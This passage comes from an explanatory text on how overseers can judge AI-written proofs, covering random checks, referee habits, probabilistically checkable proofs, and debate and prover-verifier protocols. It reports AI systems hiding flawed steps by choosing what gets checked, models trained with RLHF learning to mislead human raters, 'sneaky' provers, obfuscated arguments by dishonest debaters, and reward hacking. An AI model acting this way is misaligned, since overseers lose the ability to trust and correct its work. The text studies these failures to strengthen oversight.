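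### Estimates from the presumption of independence

Logical induction needs a long record before its probabilities are informative. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study reasoning that estimates the probability of a single statement right away. If you know the probabilities of two events but not how they are related, you multiply the probabilities to estimate the chance that both happen, as if the events were independent, and you revise the result when you notice a connection.

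The paper's main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If x being prime is independent of x + 2 being prime, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for all x below a million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs.

But x and x + 2 aren't independent. They are either both odd or both even, so the chance that neither is divisible by 2 is 1/2 instead of the 1/4 that independence would give. This doubles the estimate. The chance that neither is divisible by 3 is 1/3 instead of 4/9, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Every larger prime lowers it slightly.

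| Connections taken into account | Estimated twin prime pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,250 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 12,490 |
| Divisibility by 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 | 8,780 |
| Divisibility by every prime | 8,250 |

The true number is 8,169, so the final estimate is only 1 percent too high. But the first correction made the estimate much worse, even though it was valid. Christiano and colleagues expect this of any method, because a valid argument can include one connection and omit another that would offset it. An overseer who has followed only half of such an argument may therefore have a worse estimate than before.

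The same reasoning puts the probability that there are infinitely many twin primes at 1. Christiano and colleagues warn against taking this as certainty, since a connection that nobody has noticed could overturn it. Applying the first step to pairs that differ by 1 would again give about 6,250 expected pairs below a million and infinitely many in all. But the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The calculated probability covers chance but not the risk of an overlooked connection, so the overseer has to allow for that risk separately. If the calculation gives a claim a probability of 1, but there is a 10 percent risk of an overlooked connection that would make the claim as likely false as true, the claim's overall probability is 0.95.

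Sometimes the calculation gives a less extreme answer. SHA-256 is a widely used function that turns data into a string of 256 bits. Does any 256-bit input produce 256 zeros? If the outputs behave like independent random strings, each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of doing so, and the chance that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. Nobody could try every input, and a record of similar claims would be hard to find, but 0.63 is a reasonable starting probability.

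This kind of estimate can also correct overconfidence from a misleading run of successful cases, as with Mertens's conjecture. If the pluses and minuses in Mertens's count behaved like independent coin tosses, their sum would exceed √x infinitely often with probability 1, so the presumption of independence counts against the conjecture.

Christiano and colleagues sampled from a list of 105 pages about unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, partly because they had no formal way to rule out bad arguments for false conclusions. The figure indicates how widely the method applies but doesn't measure its error rate.

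### Making such estimates mechanical

Someone still has to judge which connections matter. Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator, to do this. It would take a statement and any number of arguments and always return a best guess, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict on a statement unless it accepts a proof.

They list six properties that it should have, including these:

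- The estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates.
- Repeating an argument should change nothing.
- If someone supplies a proof that a quantity is at least zero, the estimate shouldn't be negative.

They know of no estimator with all six. A simple candidate, which takes the midpoint between the highest proved lower bound and the lowest proved upper bound, fails the first. If nobody can prove anything about two claims, it gives a probability of 1/2 to each of the four combinations of true and false. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must hold.

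Later work has refined the goal. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, looks for a general framework for a very large class of such arguments, and studies the sum and proof properties for logic circuits. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors. People can apply this rule without an algorithm. An overseer who assigns a claim a probability of 0.8 but expects, on average, to assign it 0.7 after reading the referee's report should lower the probability to 0.7 now.

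### Learning which methods to follow

A logical inductor produces prices but has no rule for acting on them or for choosing which question to think about next. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of choice for agents that aren't logically omniscient. In this theory, each hypothesis comes with a promised reward for an agent that follows it. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the high rewards promised.

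Suppose an overseer gains 1 point by relying on a right claim, loses 9 by relying on a wrong one, and scores zero by not relying on a claim. One hypothesis is that relying on every proof that two different models have passed earns an average of 0.5 points. For that to be true, 95 percent of those proofs must be right. If only 91 percent are, the average is 0.1, and the overseer should stop believing the hypothesis, though the method still beats never relying on a claim. The overseer can learn this without giving any single proof a probability.

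This theory also depends on feedback and repeated trials, and like logical induction it sets no limit on how long it may take to find the best method. Testing every hypothesis repeatedly is dangerous if one wrong claim could do serious harm. An overseer should therefore test new methods on claims that people will settle soon and that would do little damage if wrong.

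## Choosing which steps to check

An overseer rarely has time to check every step of a long argument, so d depends on which steps they choose. Mathematicians who referee papers for journals make this choice with every paper, and several researchers have asked them how they make it.

### What referees read and what they skip

Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who worked for publishers, and collected 100 referees' reports on whether a proof was correct. Many interviewees said they work out the structure of the proof, then look for the steps they wouldn't know how to do themselves, instead of reading the paper line by line. One said they might open a 70-page paper on a familiar problem at page 37, because "this is where the action has to be".

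Referees also slow down when a theorem seems too strong for the methods used, a lemma doesn't fit what they know from other papers, or the writing suddenly becomes less detailed. They give plausible parts much less attention. One referee read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible". Greiffenhagen also cites Andersen's interviews with seven mathematicians, who typically checked in detail only the results that looked surprising or suspicious.

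This approach keeps the work manageable. Greiffenhagen's interviewees estimated they spend eight to ten hours on an average paper, though some papers take 50 or more. But referees can miss errors in the parts they skip. They seldom find a mistake that invalidates a result, and more often report a gap, which the author can usually fill. People tend to find serious mistakes later, when they try to use the result, and one interviewee thought authors find more of these mistakes than anyone else.

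Mathematicians also test proofs on examples. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine mathematicians, who all said that examples increase their confidence that a proof is correct. When a proof is confusing, one of them writes the general argument in one column and a special case in another. In an earlier study by Weber, a mathematician accepted a doubtful step, and with it the whole proof, after testing a single example.

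Weber and Mejia-Ramos describe two ways of reading, which they call zooming in and zooming out. A reader who zooms in looks for the steps that seem least certain and works on those. Suppose a proof has ten steps, nine with a 0.999 chance of being right and one with a 0.9 chance. If the steps are independent, the proof has a 0.892 chance of being sound. Confirming the weak step raises this to 0.991, but confirming one of the others raises it only to 0.893.

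A reader who zooms out asks whether the main ideas could prove the theorem. One participant said that if the key idea works, the details probably will too. This kind of reading can reveal that a method is too weak to prove the theorem, but it would usually miss a wrong sign. Its d is therefore much higher for flaws in the strategy than for local slips.

### Trusting authors, journals and other referees

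Referees also save time by trusting people. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, sent a questionnaire to 27 journal editors and received 13 replies. Of the eleven editors who answered a question about how much a referee should check, six wanted all proofs checked in detail and five wanted only some. One editor wrote that almost nothing needs checking in some situations, such as when the author is well known.

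On average, the editors thought that 52 percent of referees do a good job of checking correctness. That is a guess by a few people, but it shows why an overseer should ask what a referee did. Suppose a careful referee has a d of 0.8 and a careless one has a d of 0.2. If a paper has a starting probability of 0.7, a favorable report raises it to 0.92 if the referee was careful and 0.74 if not. An overseer who knows only that about 52 percent of referees are careful should use 0.83.

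Weber and Mejia-Ramos followed up their interviews with a 2014 survey, also titled *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, of 118 mathematicians in top US departments. Seventy-two percent agreed that it is not uncommon for them to believe a proof is correct because a journal published it. Dreher and Heinze (2018), in *Mathematicians' Criteria for Accepting Theorems and Proofs*, point out that more than half of those people had never refereed a paper for a journal. In their own survey of 243 research mathematicians, those who had refereed at least three times relied on journals much less than those who never had. Only seven had never refereed, but full professors also relied on journals less than postdocs did.

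Mathematicians may not read proofs the way they say they do. Inglis and Alcock (2018) note that 92 percent of respondents to the 2014 survey said they commonly skim a proof first. But Inglis and Alcock's eye-tracking study, *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, found no evidence of skimming. An overseer should therefore ask reviewers to mark each step as they check it, instead of relying on their memory afterward.

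Most mathematics journals use only one referee per paper. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) argues that each additional expert who finds no error makes a substantial error less likely, because experts with different backgrounds check proofs in different ways. This is a good reason to choose reviewers from different specialties, since additional reviewers add little assurance if they all check the same part of a proof and skip the same lemma.

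Agreement between referees doesn't measure d either, because two referees who overlook the same error can still agree. Geist and colleagues measured agreement between referees' recommendations on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One mathematics conference scored 0.78, while four journals and conferences in neuroscience and information science averaged 0.13. They took this as a sign, though not proof, that refereeing is more objective in mathematics. Löwe (2022) later argued in *Measuring the Agreement of Mathematical Peer Reviewers* that this statistic can't show whether mathematical knowledge is exceptionally secure.

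### The Kepler conjecture

Referees sometimes can't check an argument in full. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned it to twelve referees. After years of work, they said they were 99 percent certain of the proof but had been unable to check all the computations, as Fukui recounts.

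Hales writes in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) that the review dragged on until the referees "became exhausted and quit". According to the National Academies, Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals*, wrote to him that the referees had not been able to certify the proof and never would be. The journal published it anyway. The editors also adopted a policy for computer-assisted proofs that lets referees examine how the authors guarded against errors in the code without checking every line.

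The formula shows what the referees' 99 percent would have required, though they didn't use it to reach that figure. If the computations accounted for 10 percent of the risk and the referees could check none of them, d could be at most 0.9. Starting from p = 0.9, a clean check would then raise confidence to 0.989, close to the referees' figure. Starting from p = 0.5, it would raise confidence to only 0.91. One reason to start low was that Wu-Yi Hsiang had published a 100-page proof of the same conjecture in 1993, and other mathematicians soon found errors in it.

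In 2003, while the review was stalled, Hales launched Flyspeck, a project to write a complete formal proof. He and his colleagues finished it in August 2014 and described it in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2017). They used two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle, and covered both the text and the computations that the referees could not check.

The formal proof established that the conjecture is true. While preparing it, Hales and his colleagues found that the published proof needed a small revision, and *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* includes a list of errata. The referees were therefore right if "99 percent" meant that the theorem was true and the proof would work after minor repairs, but wrong if it meant that every step was correct as written. A single case can't show whether they were well calibrated in either sense.

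### Random checks

The simplest way to choose steps is at random. Suppose a proof has n steps and exactly one is wrong. If someone checks k different steps, chosen at random, the chance that the wrong one is among them is

d = k/n

This assumes the checker catches every error in the steps it examines. If it misses some, the overseer should multiply d by 1 minus the miss rate. For 60 random steps in a 200-step proof, d is 0.3 with a perfect checker and about 0.2 with one that misses 34 percent of errors. If the perfect checker finds no errors in those 60 steps, confidence rises from 0.7 to 0.77. To reach a d of 0.9 with a perfect checker, the overseer would have to check 180 of the 200 steps.

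Random checks are more likely to find an error when an unsound proof has several. With r wrong steps, d is about 1 − (1 − k/n)ʳ. If three of the 200 steps are wrong, 60 random checks give a d of 0.66, and a clean result raises confidence from 0.7 to 0.87. As before, the cautious choice is to assume one error.

A statistician might view the same 60 checks more favorably, because if 5 percent of steps were wrong, the chance that 60 random ones would all be right is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046. So the overseer can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5 percent. More generally, after k clean random checks, the upper limit on the error rate at the usual 95 percent confidence level is about 3/k.

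That limit is far too weak for a proof. A 5 percent error rate in a 200-step proof would mean ten wrong steps, and one is enough to make the proof unsound. Even with the 60 checked steps known to be right, finding no errors in them can't rule out eight errors among the other 140 at the same confidence level.

The same limit can be useful for a collection of separate results. Suppose an overseer picks 60 of 700 independent claims at random, and experts establish that all 60 are right. Then probably fewer than 35 of the 700 are wrong. That may be good enough for someone who will use each claim separately and can tolerate a few failures.

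### Checking the riskiest steps first

Random checks waste effort when most of the risk is in a few steps. Suppose that an unsound 40-step proof has exactly one wrong step, and that five of the steps carry 80 percent of the risk. Ten random checks still have a d of 10/40, or 0.25. If the overseer instead checks the five risky steps and five of the other 35 at random, then

d = 0.8 + 0.2 × 5/35 = 0.83

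The table shows how a clean result changes a starting probability of 0.7 under these and two other choices.

| Ten steps checked | d | Probability after a clean check |
|---|---|---|
| Ten routine steps | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| Ten random steps | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Three of the five risky steps, two routine steps mistaken for risky ones, and five random others | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| All five risky steps and five random others | 0.83 | 0.93 |

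The overseer doesn't need a perfect ranking. In the third row, identifying three of the five risky steps still gives more than twice the d of random checking.

These figures assume a perfect checker, but the risky steps are often also the hardest to check. Suppose a reader catches half of the errors in risky steps and 95 percent of those in routine ones. Checking the five risky steps and five routine ones then gives a d of 0.43. If a second reader checks the risky steps in place of the five routine checks, and independently catches half of the errors there, d rises to 0.60.

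### Ranking steps by risk, cost and what depends on them

An overseer can rank the parts of an argument by estimating each part's share of the total risk, the chance that a check would catch an error there, and the time the check would take. Multiplying the first two gives the amount the check would add to d. Dividing that amount by the time gives the gain per unit of time, and time is best spent on the parts where this is highest.

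| Part of the argument | Share of risk | Chance of catching an error | Hours | Added to d | Added per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New central lemma | 50% | 0.60 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Conditions of cited theorems | 20% | 0.90 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Long calculation, redone by computer | 20% | 0.95 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Thirty routine steps | 10% | 0.90 | 6 | 0.09 | 0.015 |

The other three parts are a better place to start than the central lemma, even though the lemma carries the most risk. Checking those three parts takes nine hours and, if the overseer finds no errors, raises confidence from 0.7 to 0.81. Checking the lemma takes ten hours and raises it only to 0.77. With 13 hours, the best choice is to check everything except the routine steps, which gives a d of 0.67 and a probability of 0.88.

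The overseer can use referees' habits to estimate each step's share of the risk. A step deserves a larger share if a specialist can't see how to do it, if the conclusion looks too strong for the method, or if the explanation suddenly becomes thin. First Proof's referees found that thin explanation is a useful warning sign in AI-written proofs too. Referees' trust in established authors is harder to apply to AI systems. Greiffenhagen's interviewees trusted authors only in areas where those authors had a good record, and an AI system may have no record on similar problems.

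Another reason to check a step is that much of the proof depends on it. Any error makes the proof unsound, but an error in a lemma that supports half the proof is usually harder to repair than one in a side calculation. Checking a lemma that several results share can also raise confidence in all of them.

In the proof networks that Viteri and DeDeo studied, a typical claim relies on only a few earlier ones, but a small fraction have hundreds of times more direct uses than average. Claims with ten times as many uses are roughly a hundred times rarer. An overseer with a map of the citations within a proof can therefore find its most heavily used claims quickly. The overseer should check the new ones first, since many people have already tested the standard ones.

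### Why some checks should stay random

An overseer who checks only the steps that look risky will never learn whether the others are as safe as they seem. In the 40-step proof, five random checks among the 35 routine steps add only 0.03 to d. But they give an error in any of those steps at least a one in seven chance of being found, even if the overseer's ranking is completely wrong.

Over many proofs, the random checks also test the ranking. If 30 percent of proofs are unsound and the ranking is right, five random checks of routine steps should find an error in about one proof in 117. Under those assumptions, the chance of finding errors in two of the first ten proofs is well under 1 percent. If that happens, the overseer should give routine steps a larger share of the risk and lower d for proofs that have already passed.

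The overseer should wait until the author has submitted a final version before randomly choosing which steps to check. An author who knows the choices in advance can put all the effort into those steps and neglect the rest.

### Probabilistically checkable proofs

Random checks can be far more powerful if the author first rewrites the proof as what computer scientists call a probabilistically checkable proof. The rewriting spreads any error so widely that a checker can probably detect it by reading a few randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is.

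An error in one bit can spread to half the entries in a table built from it. For example, take the bits 1, 0, 1 and make a table with an entry for each of the eight ways to select some, all or none of them. Each entry records whether the selected bits add up to an odd or an even number. Changing the third bit switches every entry whose selection includes it, so four of the eight entries change. For a string of any length, changing one bit likewise changes half the table.

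In the simplest version, the check works as follows:

1. The author writes a formal proof as a string of bits, with a list of equations that all hold only if every step is correct.
2. The author supplies a table of odd and even sums like the one above, for the bits and for products of pairs of bits.
3. The checker picks a random selection of the equations and adds them together.
4. The checker uses a few entries in the table to see whether the combined equation holds.
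5. A few more random entries test whether the table is consistent. For instance, the entries for two separate groups of bits must add up to the entry for both groups together.

If every equation holds, so does any sum of them. If at least one is false, the sum of a random selection fails exactly half the time. To see why, we can pair up the selections that differ only in whether they include one particular false equation. Because only odd and even matter, adding that equation makes a true sum false and a false sum true. So exactly one selection in each pair has a false sum.

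This version is impractical because the table is enormous. A string of 300 bits has more possible selections than there are atoms in the observable universe. But in 1992 Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues proved the PCP theorem, which shows that a proof can be rewritten to achieve the same effect, with a length that grows no faster than a fixed power of the original length. The checker reads a fixed number of bits and always accepts a correct proof. If the statement is false, the checker rejects at least half the time, whatever the author has written.

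Repeating the check then quickly reduces the chance of missing the problem every time. After t rounds, that chance is at most 1/2ᵗ, which is less than one in a thousand for ten rounds and one in a million for twenty. Even if the starting probability is only 0.01, ten clean rounds raise it to at least 0.91 and twenty to at least 0.9999. The misses are independent because the checker makes fresh random choices in each round, after the author has committed to the whole text. Repeated readings by GPT-5.5 had no such guarantee and added little.

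### Why this doesn't work for ordinary language

The method needs a proof in which each step is right or wrong by a fixed rule, so that the author can turn the proof into equations. A phrase such as "by standard arguments" can't be turned into an equation until someone spells out the argument, so someone has to formalize the proof first. Once they have, a proof checker such as Lean can usually check every step directly. Turning the proof into equations is therefore useful mainly when the full check would take more computing power than the overseer has. It also can't show that the formal statement matches the claim in words.

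An error in ordinary writing can be confined to one place. If an author gets a sign wrong on page 20, the other pages can look exactly as they would in a correct paper, so a reader who opens the paper at random will probably miss the mistake. Asking an AI system to explain each lemma in several ways doesn't solve this, because it may repeat the same error in every version. Even after Pseudo-Formalization, an error may be confined to a single module, and a checker that skips that module will not find it.

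Finally, checking a step written in words takes judgment. Choosing steps at random doesn't remove the checker's blind spots, so the chance of missing an error may not halve with each round.

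## When the AI chooses what can be checked

The value of a clean check also depends on who chose the steps. In the 40-step argument with a starting probability of 0.7 and at most one wrong step, ten clean random checks raise the probability to 0.76. But if an AI system can identify the weak steps in its argument and picks ten that avoid them, then however carefully the overseer reads, the check has no chance of catching the wrong step. In that case d is zero and the probability stays at 0.7.

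An AI system may have only a rough estimate of which of its steps are weak. Suppose it ranks its steps by confidence, and a wrong step has an 80 percent chance of being among the ten ranked lowest.

| Ten steps checked | d | Probability after a clean check |
|---|---|---|
| The ten the AI is least sure of | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Ten that the overseer picks at random | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Ten that the AI picks from the other 30 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
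| Ten that the AI picks, knowing where the flaw is and avoiding it | 0 | 0.70 |

The overseer sees ten correct steps in each case. If the AI chose those steps and the overseer considers the first and third rows equally likely, the average d is 0.43 and the probability is 0.80.

### How training can hide errors

An AI system can have the same effect without trying to hide its weak steps. Developers often train language models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If a rater misses an error, the answer earns as much reward as a correct one, so training tends to remove only the errors that raters catch.

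Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect under a standard training procedure. They gave people typically three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1 percent on the reading questions and 18.3 percent on the programming problems.

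That rate is 1 − d, so d fell even though the judges had the same task and time limits. If training lowers d from 0.6 to 0.4, a clean check raises confidence from 0.70 to 0.80 instead of 0.85. An overseer should therefore measure d on errors made by the current model, and measure it again after any training that rewarded the model for winning the checker's approval.

### Evidence that someone else selected

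Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can make only true statements but can choose which ones. If a buyer treats each statement as if it had turned up by chance, an arguer with enough facts to choose from can make the buyer believe almost anything.

Yudkowsky's essay makes the point with a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The probability that the coin favors heads depends on how the speaker chose what to report:

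| Speaker's rule | Probability that the coin favors heads |
|---|---|
| Report flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they are | 0.89 |
| Report three heads, picked at random, if there are at least three | 0.59 |
| Report every head | 0.06 |

Under the last rule, the speaker's silence about the other seven flips means they were all tails. The overseer should therefore update on the fact that this AI system, given how it chooses steps, offered these ten.

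Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing an argument just because someone selected the evidence for it. The overseer can still rely on ten correct steps wherever they are useful, but those steps don't support the other 30.

### When silence is bad news

In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky adds that the buyer's probability should rise while the arguer keeps making points and drop when he stops, because stopping suggests that he has none left. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom had analyzed this kind of inference in 1981, showing that if sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, buyers should read silence as a sign of the worst quality.

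Suppose five AI systems produce sound proofs 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent of the time, and each developer can publish a verified record for free. If all five developers stay silent, an overseer assigns each system the average, 50 percent. The developers of the two best systems do better by publishing. The average for the other three is then 30 percent, so the developer of the 50 percent system publishes too. That leaves an average of 20 percent, so the developer of the 30 percent system also publishes. Only the developer of the 10 percent system stays silent, and the overseer can infer that system's rate.

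This reasoning holds only if the seller knows the quality, disclosure is free, and buyers can verify what the seller discloses. Buyers must also know that the seller has the information and wants to look good.

Lean proofs come closest to meeting these conditions, because an AI system can't fake one that the kernel will accept, apart from rare bugs. But a system may fail to find a Lean proof of a true lemma. Suppose a lemma has a 0.9 chance of being true, and the AI offers a Lean proof whenever it has one. The absence of a proof then lowers that probability more if the AI can formalize a larger share of true lemmas. The probability falls to 0.64 if the AI can formalize 80 percent of them, but only to 0.86 if it can formalize 30 percent.

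The conditions mostly fail for arguments in words. The AI may not know which of its steps is wrong, and a fluent explanation of a wrong step can look like disclosure. An overseer with time to check only ten steps also can't use a full account of all 40, so the AI may omit details to keep the argument readable. A missing detail is therefore weak evidence of a flaw until the overseer asks for it. If the AI still doesn't supply it, the evidence is stronger, because the omission can no longer be explained by brevity.

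### Flaws that nobody can locate

Yudkowsky notes that courts deal with selected evidence by hearing two opposed sides, each with a motive to present what the other leaves out. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judges which is right. In a recursive debate, the systems break the disputed claim into smaller claims, pick one to dispute, and repeat until they reach a claim the judge can settle directly.

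In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe tests of this idea with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater shows that the number isn't prime with a fast test that doesn't find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of those claims is false, but if the honest debater could reliably say which, it could factor the number.

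The dishonest debater can also keep dividing the ranges. After ten rounds of halving there are 1,024 ranges, and at most two contain a factor. Even if the overseer could check a whole range perfectly, ten random checks would have a d of about 0.02. A clean result would raise confidence from 0.7 to 0.704.

The dishonest debater can make almost the same objection, saying that the proof behind the fast test must contain an error somewhere, without knowing where. In both arguments, nearly every step the judge examines is right.

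Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could learn to distrust this argument, because finding factors is known to be hard. But as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones for every physics question they had been studying. They conclude that debate can justify trust in an argument only if random checks would find a flaw. This requires an argument that is either small enough to check that way or robust enough that a few mistakes wouldn't overturn it.

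This problem differs from selective disclosure because the overseer may be free to inspect any step. The AI may not know where the flaw is either, so asking it to reveal its weak steps would not help.

### Doubly-efficient debate

One reply is to make the AI write out everything. The 2018 theory of debate gave both debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might have needed an impossibly long search to win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, remove that assumption for the honest side. If a problem takes T steps to solve, their honest debater can win with work proportional to about T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant as T grows. They also proved one of their main theorems in Lean.

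In the simplest case, one AI system writes out its reasoning in full. A second reads all of it and flags one step as wrong, and a person judges only that step. For the 40-step argument, one random check has a d of 0.025 and raises confidence from 0.7 to 0.705. Now suppose the second system finds the wrong step 80 percent of the time and the person recognizes the error in 90 percent of those cases. One check then has a d of 0.72, and if the person judges the flagged step correct, confidence rises to 0.89.

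The theorem depends on three things that an overseer can't take for granted:

- The reasoning must be written out so fully that people could verify all of it if they had enough time.
- The AI systems must be able to predict how people would judge each step.
- People must judge a single step reliably.

There is some evidence against the last assumption. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites experiments by William Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

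Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate also needs two equally able systems, one of which has an incentive to be truthful. Two copies of one model are equally able, but they may share blind spots.

### Prover-estimator debate

Writing out every step gives up the main attraction of recursive debate, which was that nobody had to produce the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the recursion but change what the second debater does. It no longer has to find the flaw:

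1. The prover answers a question and breaks its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and states whether its probability is too low, too high or about right.
4. The two repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

In each round, the prover earns a reward if it correctly identifies whether the estimator's probability was too high or too low. Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 0.9 chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1 and the prover gains little. If the prover repeats this, the next estimate is off by about 0.01. The prover can't win by pointing to a mistake in the probabilities, because it doesn't know which subclaim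 is false either.

But a true argument can look just as doubtful. The honest prover can win only if it can answer every subclaim and the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. Suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be overturned to change the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, because a 1 percent risk in each can add up to 10 percent.

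Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that with k levels of recursion, an honest prover with a stable argument has an expected payoff of at least

1 / ρᵏ⁺¹

For any prover, there is also an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρᵏ⁺¹ + η

Here η allows for the estimator's imperfection. The estimator can reduce η by using more computing power, in proportion to 1/η². In the right kind of equilibrium, a prover with stable, answerable arguments almost always gives correct answers.

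With three levels, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. The estimator needs about 1,500 times as much computing power when ρ is 10 to keep η equally small relative to that payoff. The method is therefore well suited to a conclusion that rests on many overlapping pieces of evidence and poorly suited to a mathematical proof in which every step is necessary.

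The upper limit on a dishonest prover's payoff holds even when arguments are unstable. If only unstable arguments are available, the method errs on the side of rejecting true claims. An overseer can therefore treat a win by the prover as evidence for the claim, but a loss may mean only that no sufficiently stable argument was available.

The paper's main theorem, which is about checking arguments, had an error in an earlier version because of how that version defined stability. Three of the authors found and fixed the error.

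### Committing to an argument before the check

Chen and colleagues' method doesn't use a second debater. It applies when the result would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgments it depends on were wrong. The AI first commits to its answers by sending a checksum, a short string calculated from all of them. The overseer then asks about a few answers, and the protocol tests whether the replies match the checksum. This makes it hard for the AI to change an answer after learning which ones the overseer will examine.

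Suppose a result can change only if more than 5 percent of the judgments are wrong. Sixty random checks then have a d of at least 0.95, whether the argument involves a thousand judgments or a million. If the checks find no errors, confidence rises from 0.7 to 0.98. The protocols are more complicated than this, because the answer to one question can depend on the answer to another. But in their most efficient version, the number of human judgments is still proportional to 1 divided by the share of judgments that can be wrong without changing the result.

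No method of this kind can work for every argument. Chen and colleagues cite a proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, and explain that if a result depends on every judgment being right, the overseer may have to check them all. A later paper, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), also covers only robust results, which don't depend on every judgment being right. Overseers can sometimes make a result robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless judgments, but a proof still depends on each of its necessary steps.

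### Training AI systems to give checkable answers

Developers can also train an AI system to write arguments in which errors are easier to see. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker model (the verifier) judges them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI on grade-school math problems. They rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier of correct solutions when they had told it to be "helpful", and of wrong solutions when they had told it to be "sneaky". They then trained a new verifier on the results and repeated the process for several rounds.

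They prove that the ideal form of this game has an equilibrium exactly when the verifier can accept every helpful solution and reject every wrong one. The proof lets the prover use any strategy, but a trained model can learn only some strategies, and training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether the results carried over to people by giving human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When they trained the prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became hard to follow. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from before training. When they used the game, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately over successive rounds, and ended up about as accurate as they had been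 on solutions from before training. The game improved the prover's performance about half as much as training only for correct answers would have.

Contractors became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions, although this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. An overseer who doesn't know how a model is behaving can't assume that the helpful prover's figures apply. The experiment provides some evidence that training of this kind can raise d for ordinary mistakes, but not that it can do so when an AI system is trying to get a wrong answer accepted.

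Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the loss of performance by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. The solver was right on 57.0 percent of 1,024 test problems and the translator on 56.9 percent, compared with 22.3 percent for a model trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game. The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8 percent of the time.

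Like a Lean translation, a rewritten argument can keep the original answer but change the reasoning, so checking the rewrite doesn't verify the original argument. Kim and Lee did no human study, so their results don't show whether people find the translations easier to judge.

### Newer experiments on debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether adding an opponent helps when a model trains against a weaker judge. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge read only the solution in the baseline, while in debate it also read a critique written by the model being trained.

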